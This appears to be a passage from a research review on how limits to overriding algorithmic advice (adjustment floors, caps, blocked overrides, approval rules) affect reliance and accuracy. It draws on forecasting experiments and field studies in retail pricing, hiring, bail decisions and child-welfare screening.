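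Two forecasting experiments come closest to testing how limits on overriding algorithmic advice affect reliance over repeated decisions. One set a minimum size for adjustments over 41 forecasts. The other capped the size of adjustments for ten forecasts, then let people choose a method for ten more.

### Forty-one months with an adjustment floor

In the experiment by Goodwin and colleagues, students played forecasters at a manufacturer that supplied supermarkets. Each student worked through 41 simulated months for a single product, starting with a graph of the previous 30. Every month the program showed a statistical forecast and a message board. In nine months the board carried notice of a sales promotion, which the statistical forecast did not take into account, and listed the estimated effects of similar past promotions. These estimates were a fairly good guide to the effect of the coming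 promotion (correlation 0.74). In seven months the board carried only rumours and managers' hunches, some of which contradicted each other. There was no news in the other 25 months.

The sensible policy was to adjust the forecast only for promotions. Among the 44 students who could adjust it freely, 83% of changes in promotion months improved the forecast, compared with 30% in rumour months and 21% in ordinary months.

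Another 44 students worked under the adjustment floor, and 42 received guidance. The guidance warned students against changing forecasts in months without a promotion and prompted them when they were about to leave a promotion forecast unchanged.

| | Free to change | Adjustment floor | Guidance | Statistical forecast, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts changed, ordinary months | 21% | 15% | 16% | – |
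| Forecasts changed, rumour months | 51% | 39% | 39% | – |
| Forecasts changed, promotion months | 76% | 61% | 88% | – |
| Average size of a change | 23.2% | 31.2% | 16.9% | – |
| Error, ordinary months | 22.9% | 24.7% | 22.8% | 19.6% |
| Error, rumour months | 26.3% | 33.5% | 25.4% | 22.4% |
| Error, promotion months | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 30.2% |
| Error, all months | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% | 22.4% |

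The shares of forecasts that students changed combine the percentages Goodwin and colleagues report for each step of the students' decisions. Error is the average percentage gap between the forecast and the simulation's underlying demand before the program added random noise.

The floor cut needless changes, but it also cut useful ones. Students under the floor changed 243 promotion forecasts, compared with 301 in the unrestricted group. Only 14 of the 58 missing changes were ones that students gave up on after running into the floor. The other 44 were missing because students under the floor tried to make changes less often. The floor seems to have discouraged many more changes than it blocked, perhaps because a few refusals gave students the impression that they were supposed to leave the program's forecasts alone.

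When students under the floor did change a forecast, they changed it by about a third more than the unrestricted group. Their forecasts were significantly less accurate overall, with an average error 3.7 percentage points higher. About 37% of that extra error came from promotion months, 33% from rumour months and 30% from ordinary months, although ordinary months made up 61% of the total. The gap almost disappears when error is measured against actual sales, which include noise (25.4% against 25.1%). The floor therefore clearly worsened the part of the forecast that students could influence, but a company that compared forecasts only with actual sales might not have noticed.

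### Why the floor failed

Large changes in company records tended to be well informed, which is why a floor seems promising. But under a floor, people can make a large change without any new information, so the size of a change is a much weaker sign of how well informed it is.

The floor blocked 169 changes that students tried to make. They dropped 79 and enlarged the other 90. In promotion months, 25 of the 34 enlarged changes improved the forecast, compared with 8 of 56 in other months.

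Enlarging a change to meet the floor sometimes makes sense. If the floor forbids changes of 31 units or less, the smallest permitted change is 32, which improves the forecast only if the correction it needs is more than 16. A student whose best guess was 25 should therefore have gone up to 32. One whose best guess was 10 should have made no change, because if that guess was right, a change of 32 would leave the forecast off by 22 instead of 10.

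Enlarged changes were only part of the problem. In months without a promotion, 193 of the 223 changes that were big enough to pass the floor at the first attempt failed to improve the forecast. Some of the students who made these changes may have learned where the floor was and made their first attempt above it.

That possibility makes the evidence on learning hard to interpret. Students hit the floor less often as the months passed, but they could have been tinkering less or making bigger changes from the start. Goodwin and colleagues therefore compared the first 15 months with the last 15, counting how often students changed a forecast when there was no promotion or left it alone when there was one. In ordinary months these mistakes became less common in the unrestricted group too, and neither the floor nor the guidance produced any extra improvement. Errors did not change significantly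 in any group. Students with the floor attempted fewer changes but spent about as long on their forecasts.

The experiment offered no financial rewards, so some students may not have tried hard. The researchers identified 12 who looked careless or confused, including 10 who had lowered the forecast in at least four of the nine promotion months. The results were similar when these 12 were left out.

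The floor probably made reliance more variable, because students under it left more forecasts untouched and made larger changes to the rest. But Goodwin and colleagues did not report how much each student's adjustments varied, so the pattern may instead come from differences between students.

Guidance led students to adjust for promotions more often, but it didn't make their forecasts more accurate than the unrestricted group's. When the program prompted students to change a promotion forecast, they did so 48% of the time. Of those changes, 61% improved the forecast, compared with 80% of the changes students made without a prompt. Students may have needed more help deciding how much to correct a forecast than whether to correct it.

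All three groups beat the unchanged statistical forecast in promotion months, but none beat it over all 41 months. A company knows when a promotion is coming, so it could permit changes in those months only. If students had changed promotion forecasts as the unrestricted group did and left the rest alone, the average error would have been 20.8%, lower than for any group in the table. This assumes that the rule wouldn't change how students handled promotions, and the floor's effect on promotion months is a good reason to doubt that. Still, a rule based on the reason for a change is harder to get around than one based on its size, at least when the company can check the reason.

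### Ten forecasts under an imposed rule, then a choice

Dietvorst and colleagues came closer to testing a cap over time. In their two-round study, 818 people on Mechanical Turk predicted students' test scores, ten in each round, with help from a statistical model. This time the researchers assigned the rule for the first round. Half had to accept the model's forecasts, a quarter could change each one by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely.

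After the first ten forecasts, participants rated their satisfaction with the method and their confidence in it. They then learned their average error and their bonus, and picked a method for the second round. Everyone could choose to use the model's forecasts alone, their own forecasts alone, or the model's forecasts with changes. The group that had been limited to changes of 10 percentiles in the first round kept that limit, and the group that had been able to change forecasts without limit could still do so. Half of the must-accept group were offered changes with the 10-percentile limit, and the other half were offered changes without a limit.

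People who had to accept the model's forecasts were clearly less satisfied than people in the other two groups. They were also slightly less confident, though that difference could be due to chance. The capped and free groups were about equally satisfied and confident. These ratings show no sign that people resented a limit of 10 percentiles, but ten online forecasts may be too few for resentment to build up.

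In Dietvorst and colleagues' earlier manuscript, satisfaction and confidence fell significantly after participants learned how large their errors had been, but only in the must-accept group, even though its forecasts had been slightly more accurate than the other groups'. Being able to change the forecasts a little seemed to keep people from thinking less of the method after it erred. The published article leaves this result out of its main text because participants gave their second ratings after reading about two other methods. Learning that they might have been allowed to change the forecasts may have lowered the must-accept group's ratings, regardless of how large their errors were.

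In the second round, more than 80% of each group used the model in some form. 53% of the capped group chose to keep making capped changes, and 51% of the free group chose to keep making free ones. The cap therefore did not make people less likely to keep their method after using it and seeing its errors.

Being able to change the model's forecasts in the first round also made people more willing to give up that ability. For the second round, 30% of them chose the unchangeable model, compared with 12% of those who couldn't change forecasts in the first. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that adjusting the model's forecasts raised people's opinion of it relative to themselves, and the ratings at the end of the study fit this. The must-accept group had more confidence in their own forecasts and thought them more accurate than the model's, while the capped and free groups had more confidence in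 the model and thought the two were about equally accurate.

The article mentions another explanation in a footnote. In the first round, the must-accept group only looked at forecasts and made none of their own, so they got no feedback on their own judgment. People who have never tried to predict a stranger's test score may think it is easier than it is. To separate the effect of authority from that of experience, an experiment would need to have the must-accept group make practice forecasts that didn't count and then tell them how far off they were.

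The table shows how people did in the second round, according to the method they chose.

| Method in the second round | Average distance from the model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecasts, unchanged | 0 | 18.20 |
| Model's forecasts, changed by up to 10 percentiles | 5.04 | 17.90 |
| Model's forecasts, changed freely | 7.67 | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts, without seeing the model's | 14.72 | 24.50 |

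Selection may explain part of these gaps. But participants were randomly assigned to be offered either capped or free changes. Counting everyone, regardless of what they chose, the group offered capped changes made smaller errors and earned more on average than the group offered free changes. Results were similar in the first round, where the must-accept group was the most accurate, followed by the capped group and then the free group. The stakes were small, since the average bonus in that round was 19 cents for the must-accept and capped groups and 18 cents for the free group. As in the other test-score experiments, participants had no information that the model lacked, so the less they changed its forecasts, the better they did.

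The first-round rule may also have affected how far people later moved from the model. Among people who chose capped changes in the second round, those who had to accept the model in the first round moved its forecasts by 5.31 percentiles, compared with 4.65 for those who had already worked with a cap. Among people who chose free changes, the figures were 8.26 and 6.84. The must-accept group may have been making up for lost freedom (reactance), or they may not yet have discovered how hard the task was. Selection is a less likely explanation. Far more people in the capped and free groups switched to the unchangeable model, and they were probably the ones who adjusted least, which should have raised the average adjustment among those who remained.

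The study can't show whether a cap still affects people after it is removed, because nobody in the capped group could choose unrestricted changes in the second round. It also doesn't report how much each person's changes varied. The researchers have published their data, so someone could calculate this variation and compare the two groups after applying a cap of 10 to the unrestricted group's answers.

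*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* gives a longer view of adoption, though not of reliance, through a pricing experiment with five games. Adoption fell most steeply among participants who had to accept the algorithm's prices, so being able to override the algorithm seems to have slowed the loss of users. In the group that could override, both firms in a market chose the algorithm in 62% to 72% of cases, with only a moderate decline. In the must-accept group, both firms used it in only about a quarter of markets after the first game.

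### How reliance moves when nothing limits it

People's reliance on algorithmic advice changes with experience even when they can override it freely. A change in reliance under a cap on overrides is therefore weak evidence of the cap's effect unless we know how reliance would have changed without the cap.

In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller tested whether one bad forecast puts people off an algorithm for good. Their 87 participants, all in the United Kingdom, played managers of a flood protection organisation. In each of ten rounds, they predicted a river's next turning point, which set how high to stack sandbags, then saw a forecast and could revise their prediction. Some believed the forecasts came from an algorithm and others believed they came from a human expert, but both groups saw the same numbers. The first forecast was badly wrong, and participants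 who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens. The other nine forecasts were good. After every round, participants saw the true water level and their penalty.

The bad forecast affected reliance on the algorithm and the expert about equally, as the change in weight of advice (WOA) from the first round to the second was similar for both. From the second round to the tenth, WOA rose by 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert, or by 0.32 more after adjusting for participants' initial expectations. Over all ten rounds, WOA averaged 0.40 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the expert.

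This is encouraging but weak evidence of recovery. The comparison between the second and tenth rounds is based on 76 people, and both estimates have a large standard error (0.15). Every participant got the bad forecast, so the experiment can't show whether reliance on the algorithm was recovering from an error or would have risen anyway. The analysis also used a single round at each end of the recovery, so one unusual round could make a big difference. Leffrang and colleagues calculated WOA from absolute distances, which gives someone who moves 10 units away from the advice the same score as someone who moves 10 units towards it. Some of the measured reliance could therefore be movement away from the advice.

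People may not learn that an advisor is bad unless someone tells them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them in a chat window with GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. It was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and in the fifth it always argued against the student's answer. In the experiment summarised below, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The figures show how often they ended up agreeing with the model when it had argued against their first answer.

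| Assistant's record | First conversation | Fourth conversation | Fifth conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Never right | 56% | 35% | 61% |

Over the first four conversations, students adapted mostly by relying less on the assistants that made mistakes. Reliance on those assistants then jumped in the fifth conversation, even though they had been wrong all four times. The likely reason is that students had been very sure of their own answers to the questions in the first four conversations (91% confident on average) but had mostly been guessing on the question in the fifth (21%).

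Students with the never-right assistant knew that it was unreliable. When asked afterwards how often it had been wrong, they gave an average rating of 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first four conversations, the questions had only two options, so they could have found the right answer by choosing the one the assistant rejected. Yet about a third of them still switched to its answer in the fourth conversation.

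Without feedback, this learning disappeared. Jones and colleagues report that when people learned the correct answers, they followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. When they didn't, they followed helpful assistants 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, and there was no evidence that a good record made an assistant more persuasive. In another of the experiments, which gave feedback, people followed AI advisors more than human ones (83% against 65%), and a good record helped the AI more than the humans. Good forecasts similarly helped the algorithm more than the expert in the river experiment. These figures may not apply to a program that only displays a number, because interactive conversations persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the assistant's answer did.

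When people use one system for several tasks, their reliance on it in each task also depends on how it performed in the previous one. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people make 7,200 decisions about whether to accept an AI's output or act on their own when checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The AI was simulated, with prepared answers and a fixed accuracy in each task. Participants' beliefs about that accuracy largely determined whether they accepted its output, and those beliefs partly carried over between tasks. Participants who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy in the two tasks was unrelated.

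Within a task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, which treats a starting belief as if it came from a certain number of earlier observations. For example, someone might start out thinking that an AI is right 70% of the time, and hold that belief as firmly as if they had seen it get 7 out of 10 answers right. If they then see it get only 4 of the next 10 right, the total is 11 out of 20, so they should lower their estimate to 55%. Someone who revised half as much would lower it only to 62.5%.

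Both habits affect how much reliance varies. Slow updating makes reliance steadier than it should be after an AI's accuracy changes. Beliefs carried over from another task make two people treat the same case differently, or one person treat it differently on different days, for reasons unrelated to the case. If an override limit is introduced while these habits are affecting reliance, researchers could easily attribute to it a change that was already under way. However, Biswas and colleagues' participants only accepted or rejected advice, so the experiment did not measure how far people would adjust a numerical recommendation.

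### Whether a cap slows learning

A cap limits how much a planner's mistakes can affect the forecast, but it may also make those mistakes harder for the planner to notice. Suppose the algorithm forecasts 600 units and the planner wants 700, but a cap of 20 holds the forecast at 620. If 600 sell, the planner's forecast misses by 20 instead of 100, so a planner who looks only at that error has little reason to reconsider.

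A simple model shows how much slower learning could be. Suppose a planner's adjustments are worthless, meaning that they have no connection with the algorithm's errors, but the planner doesn't know this. If the algorithm's forecast is too low by e and the planner raises it by a, the squared error changes by:

(e − a)² − e² = a² − 2ae

The algorithm's errors average out to zero, so the average change is a², which is the harm the planner has to detect. But in any one month the adjustment may help or hurt by luck, and the change has a standard deviation of 2aσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the algorithm's errors. The planner needs about 16σ²/a² forecasts for the average harm to be two standard errors above zero, a common threshold.

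If σ is 100 units, a planner who always adjusts by 100 can find out in about 16 forecasts, while a planner capped at 20 needs about 400. At one forecast a month, the first planner needs about 16 months and the second about 33 years. Each of the capped planner's mistakes adds much less squared error, but the total added before the planner finds out is the same in both cases, at 160,000.

This result depends on planners judging themselves by the errors in the forecasts they send out. A planner who remembers wanting 700 and sees that 600 sold can work out how far off 700 would have been. Companies can also record the number a planner wanted before the cap applied and score it, so that planners don't have to rely on memory. A planner could then learn how accurate those numbers are in about 16 forecasts with the cap still in place, and the added squared error would be only 6,400.

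The experimental evidence on this question is indirect. In the two-round study, Dietvorst and colleagues told people only their average error over ten forecasts, which should have made it hard for the capped group to judge their own contributions. Yet the capped group rated their own forecasts no higher, relative to the model's, than the free group did. Both groups thought they were about as accurate as the model, although people who forecast without it made much larger errors. The must-accept group was the most mistaken. So people with a cap of 10 percentiles don't seem to have been much worse at judging their own accuracy than people with no cap, but having no chance to forecast may have made this judgment much harder. Participants gave these opinions after the second round, though, when many had switched to a different method.

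People might learn more if they sometimes had to do without the algorithm. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) compared a group that saw an algorithm's risk assessment for every prediction with groups that saw it for only some. People were much more attentive to the advice when they got it only some of the time. Their own first predictions improved significantly in two of the groups with occasional advice, but not in the group that got advice at random or the one that always got it. Occasional advice limits the algorithm's role without reducing people's authority, so it could be an alternative to a cap for a company that wants its staff to keep improving.

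Feedback also seems to matter for how well people and AI systems do together. Berger and colleagues compared the accuracy of people using AI with that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did slightly worse in studies without feedback (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better in studies with it (by 0.12), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider in studies that explained the AI's answers, where the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations without feedback and better by 0.30 with it. The evidence was much stronger for the first of these figures than for the second. Explanations may only help people who can check whether the AI turned out to be right.

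None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so those with feedback may differ from the others in many ways. In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow individual decisions, people came to side with a more accurate AI when the task gave them useful signals, but not otherwise. A direct test of whether caps slow learning would assign both the cap and the feedback at random. Some capped participants would learn only how far off their final forecasts were, while others would also learn how far off they would have been without the cap.

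## Field experiments and workplace records of overrides

Unlike most participants in the laboratory and online experiments, employees who override an algorithm at work may have information that the algorithm lacks, and their mistakes can cost the employer a lot of money. The clearest evidence comes from companies that randomly allowed overrides for some products or stores and blocked them for others. Ordinary workplace records cover many more decisions but are harder to interpret because employees choose which cases to override.

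### Forecasters who could intervene at two steps or six

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, worked with a multinational consumer goods company that supplies one of China's largest online retailers. The company's software forecast demand for 1,888 products from past sales, the retailer's demand signals and the promotion schedule. It combined a neural network with a standard statistical method for extrapolating from past values.

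Each forecast went through six steps, from checking the data to releasing the final number. The researchers randomly assigned every product to one of three arrangements for 50 weeks. Under *automation* (873 products), nobody intervened. Under *adjustable automation* (746 products), forecasters could intervene at the two main steps, where the software estimated the retailer's share of demand and set how much weight to give the retailer's forecast against the company's own. Under *augmentation* (269 products), they could intervene at all six steps. The last group was smaller because augmentation required more work from the company's 15 forecasters.

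These arrangements limit where in the process a person can step in, not the size or number of changes. Intervening took the forecasters time, and they knew the company was recording what they did but did not know they were part of an experiment.

The table shows the average error in the final week as a percentage of actual demand, after adjusting for differences in product price, turnover and type. New products are those launched within the previous six months.

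| Arrangement | New, 2 weeks ahead | New, 13 weeks ahead | Established, 2 weeks ahead | Established, 13 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 81% | 105% | 50% | 159% |
| Adjustable automation | 100% | 92% | 31% | 135% |
| Augmentation | 199% | 223% | 55% | 78% |

Intervention at every step halved the error in long-range forecasts for established products compared with automation, but more than doubled it for new ones. Intervention at two steps worked best for forecasts of established products two weeks ahead. For new products, the differences between intervening at two steps and not intervening could be due to chance. Revilla and colleagues suggest that people who know a product's history can recognise an unusual change in demand, while people with little history to use mistake random movements for a pattern.

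The size of these effects is uncertain. The results come from a single week in April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting retail. At 13 weeks, the software on its own also did worse on established products than on new ones, although it had far more data about the established products. People may therefore have been correcting a fault in the software's long-range forecasts, and a better model would have left them less to correct. The article's description of the 13-week measure is also ambiguous. It could mean the forecast as a percentage of sales, in which case 100% would be perfect. On that reading, full intervention would still be best for established products and worst for new ones.

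Revilla and colleagues did not report how often the forecasters made changes or how large those changes were. Their experiment shows how permission to intervene affected accuracy, but it doesn't measure reliance, compare individual forecasters or track any forecaster's habits over the 50 weeks.

### Merchants who could keep a part on the shelf

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a similar test of stock decisions at a car-parts retailer. The retailer's software flagged parts for removal from particular stores, and merchants, the employees who manage the product range, could overrule it and keep a part on sale. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores, whatever the merchant decided, and followed the merchant in the rest.

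Because merchants choose which parts to override, those parts may be unusual. This design includes the same part in both groups of stores, so an unusual part can't make one group look better than the other.

The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profits on parts whose sales were still growing but reduced them on parts with mature or declining sales. The gain on a typical growing part was roughly three times the loss on a typical older one, so there must have been many more older parts to produce an overall loss. If the company had allowed overrides only for growing parts, it would have kept the gains and avoided the losses, as long as merchants didn't start describing more parts as growing.

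These results seem to contradict those of Revilla and colleagues, whose forecasters did harm on new products and helped on established ones, but the tasks were different. A part whose sales are only starting to rise may look weak in past data, and a merchant who knows why demand is about to grow can correct for that. Revilla's forecasters had to estimate demand for products with hardly any sales record. A product's age is therefore a poor guide to where a company should allow overrides. Whether the employee knows something specific that the software doesn't account for seems to matter more.

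The experiment measured profits by part and store. It compared merchants' decisions as a group with the software's, so it can't show whether a few merchants caused most of the losses or whether individual merchants were consistent.

### Blocked price cuts at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, blocked its managers' overrides in two randomised experiments. In the company's normal process, described in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024), an algorithm forecasts demand at 15 discount levels each week and chooses one for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialise in a part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace that discount with a larger one but not a smaller one. They propose the same discount in every country.

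Category managers can easily override the algorithm. Pricing managers have to approve overrides, but they do so in batches that can contain thousands of products, and they check only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country. Overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. For each override, Zalando's software predicted the profit margin at the algorithm's price and at the manager's. To limit the risk to the business, the researchers included only the half of overrides whose predicted margins compared worst with the algorithm's. They then blocked these overrides in randomly selected product groups. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, lasted 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted effect on profit margin.

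The table shows the effect of blocking on products that managers had tried to override.

| Overrides blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those predicted to be the worst half | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| All approved overrides | +14% | −39% | −38% | No clear change |

The 237% figure is large partly because the products in the first experiment were earning little to begin with, and some were losing money under the managers' prices.

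The second experiment showed no clear overall effect on profit, but the results differed when Huelden and colleagues divided the overrides at the median of predicted quality. Blocking the better half reduced profits, while blocking the worse half appeared to increase them, although that increase could be due to chance. A complete ban would therefore prevent good decisions as well as bad ones, while a rule that blocked only the overrides predicted to be poor could keep most of the benefit of managers' knowledge.

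Unlike a cap or a floor, such a rule restricts overrides according to their predicted results rather than their size. Its weakness is that the company's own software makes the prediction. If a manager knows about a fashion trend that the software can't detect, the software will probably underrate the manager's price. The ranking still separated profitable overrides from unprofitable ones, perhaps because many of the unprofitable ones had a fault that software could easily detect. Managers applied uniform discounts despite differences in demand between countries, and prices varied more from country to country once the researchers blocked these discounts. A company could address that fault directly by letting managers choose the countries in which a discount applies.

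The category managers in the first experiment didn't know that anyone was blocking their proposals, so the comparison is clean but doesn't show how people react to a limit. Managers who knew about the rule might make fewer proposals, or learn which ones get past the filter, as students did when they made larger changes to meet a minimum adjustment size. Two weeks is also a short time to judge a price cut. Managers often propose one to clear excess stock, and clothes that don't sell now may need a deeper discount later. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, which gave them unusual access but also a stake in the company's systems. They didn't report results for individual managers.

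People with the final say don't always make the result worse on average. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to produce investment advice from an AI alone and advice on which a human banker had the final say. The banker's involvement didn't reduce the quality of the advice.

### What a record of overrides leaves out

Most companies never run such experiments and have only their records. The simplest analysis compares cases where employees overrode the algorithm's advice with cases where they accepted it, but this comparison can give the wrong answer even when the records are perfect.

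Comparing the errors of overridden and accepted forecasts can make helpful overrides look harmful, because the overridden cases may have been harder to predict in the first place. Suppose a planner handles 500 forecasts and overrides the 100 that involve promotions, which are hard to predict. The overridden forecasts miss by 30% on average, and the accepted ones miss by 15%. The software alone would have missed the promotions by 45%, so the planner reduced the error on them by a third.

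Demand forecasting avoids this problem because a company can keep the software's original forecast and later compare both it and the planner's adjusted forecast with actual sales. Fildes and Goodwin's findings about the size and direction of adjustments rest on such comparisons, so they hold even though planners chose which forecasts to change. Those planners could usually change any forecast they liked, and doing so took little time. But the records pool the work of many planners, and a company average can't show how steady any one of them was.

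Even here, the decision can affect the outcome. If a planner accepts a forecast of 600 and the factory makes 600, the company can't sell more than that, even if customers want 710. It will record sales of 600, and the forecast will look perfect. If the planner had wanted to raise the forecast to 700 but gave up, that judgment will look wrong.

In other settings, the outcome may be missing. Employers never learn how rejected applicants would have performed, and judges never learn what jailed defendants would have done if released. Records also rarely include overrides that people considered but dropped because they required too much paperwork or a supervisor's signature. The harder it is to override, the more selective a sample the recorded overrides are likely to be, so two offices with different rules can have recorded overrides of very different quality even if their staff are equally skilled.

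### Hiring managers who overrule a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality and reasoning. An algorithm then rated them green (high potential), yellow or red, based on how earlier workers with similar answers had done in the job.

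The companies encouraged their hiring managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred, with no formal penalty for overruling the test. The managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they wouldn't have had to work with anyone they chose poorly.

Companies introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer. This was valuable to the companies because half of all workers left within about 99 days, and workers spent the first several weeks in paid training.

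The researchers counted an *exception* whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or hired a red applicant while a green or yellow one went unhired. They divided the number of exceptions by the maximum the manager could have made with the same applicants and number of vacancies, and this rate averaged 22%.

Among managers at the same location with similar groups of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who stayed for less time, by about 6% for each standard deviation increase in the exception rate. This is the opposite of what we would expect if managers made exceptions only when they had good private information. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from introducing the test.

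Nobody assigned exception rates at random, so managers who made many exceptions may have faced different circumstances from those who made few. The records' biggest gap is the lack of data on job offers. If every green applicant turns a job down and the manager then hires a yellow one, the records show an exception even though the manager followed the test. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where such false exceptions should be less common, and got similar results.

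They could also observe some of the applicants whom managers had passed over, because managers occasionally hired a lower-rated applicant first and a higher-rated one in a later month. Green applicants passed over for red ones stayed about 14% longer than those red applicants, and yellow applicants passed over for red ones stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for yellow ones stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. These comparisons leave out applicants who were never hired, who may have been weaker than those whom managers eventually hired.

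The researchers found no sign that managers who made more exceptions were accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers. The people they hired did not appear more productive in the data on output per hour, which covered about a quarter of all hires.

These findings give strong reason to suspect that many exceptions were mistakes, but they don't show what would happen if exceptions were banned. Hoffman and colleagues mention limiting the number of exceptions as one possible policy, but warn that less discretion could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of good ones. They also expect managers' judgment to be more valuable in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

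### Judges who depart from an algorithm's recommendation

The problem of missing outcomes is more serious in bail decisions. A judge sees an algorithm's recommendation and decides whether to release a defendant before trial. If the judge releases someone against the recommendation, the court can later see whether the defendant missed a hearing or was arrested again. If the judge jails someone the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody can tell whether jail was necessary.

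Differences between judges can partly fill this gap. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 60 get into trouble. The lenient judge releases the same kinds of people plus 200 more, and 120 of the 800 get into trouble. The extra 200 therefore account for 60 cases, so researchers can estimate a 30% risk for the kind of defendants whom only the strict judge jails. They still have to extrapolate to the remaining 200, the kind of defendants both judges jail. The method also depends on cases reaching judges more or less at random, and on judges broadly agreeing about who is riskier.

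In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed quasi-experimental methods to measure the quality of overrides despite the missing outcomes. They applied these methods to judges' decisions in a US city, using data that begin in October 2016, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than random overrides would have. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

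This finding is about differences between people, which the experiments on products and stores couldn't show. Averaging over all the judges would have made overrides look simply harmful. Angelova and colleagues found some evidence that the best judges were more likely than other judges to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

A tight limit on all judges would prevent many bad overrides, but it would also restrict the few judges whose overrides were worth having. The court could try to give those judges more authority, but it would need a long record for each judge to tell skill from luck, and some outcomes in that record would be missing.

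Judges are free to depart from an algorithm's recommendation, but they can be criticized for a release that ends badly. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation is less exposed to criticism if the decision turns out badly. This supports McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which judges follow an algorithm partly to protect themselves. High agreement rates may therefore overstate how often judges think the algorithm is right.

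### Call workers who overrode faulty scores

The strongest field evidence in favour of letting people override algorithmic advice comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that condenses hundreds of items from government records into a score from 1 to 20. The tool predicts, among other things, whether the authorities will later remove a child from home.

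Workers could depart from most scores on their own authority. But if a child on a call scored 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the screen labelled an investigation as mandatory, and a worker who wanted to close the case needed a supervisor's approval. This limit was one-sided, since a worker who wanted to investigate a low-scoring call needed no such approval.

The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs. Database queries had returned zeros in place of the correct values, so workers had seen incorrect scores, though most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and used the fault to test whether workers could tell when the tool was wrong.

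Two calls might both show a score of 12, which is correct for the first but should be 18 for the second. Workers who looked only at the score would investigate both equally often. If they investigate the second more often, they must be using something besides the score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers' decisions had changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. They could look up the underlying records and hear what the caller said. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes their success partly to this access to the correct information. The approval rule therefore didn't stop workers from correcting the tool, though it may have discouraged some good corrections, which would have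 gone unrecorded.

A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the model's corrected score. The corrected score is itself only a prediction, so agreement with it doesn't prove that the worker made the best decision for the child. The errors also weren't random. Missing data could affect the score most for families with long histories in government records, and workers might have treated those families differently even if the scores had been right.

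Comparing workers with one another would be harder still. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explains that the hotline's workers receive calls according to their shifts, and that different kinds of calls come in at different times. A worker who overrides more often may just work shifts with more difficult calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly compare calls with correct scores to calls with incorrect ones, which doesn't show how much workers differed or how consistent each one was.

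The hotline workers seem to have done much better than most of the judges and hiring managers, but the studies measured different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether people override more often when the algorithm is wrong, while the other two studies measured whether overrides improve decisions overall. Someone can override more often when the algorithm is wrong without improving decisions overall.

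A hypothetical worker does a task with only two possible answers, and overrides half of an algorithm's wrong recommendations and a fifth of its right ones. The table shows 1,000 of this worker's decisions with a good algorithm and 1,000 with a poor one.

| | Good algorithm | Poor algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Right without overrides | 900 | 600 |
| Mistakes the worker corrects | 50 | 200 |
| Right answers the worker spoils | 180 | 120 |
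| Right with overrides | 770 | 680 |

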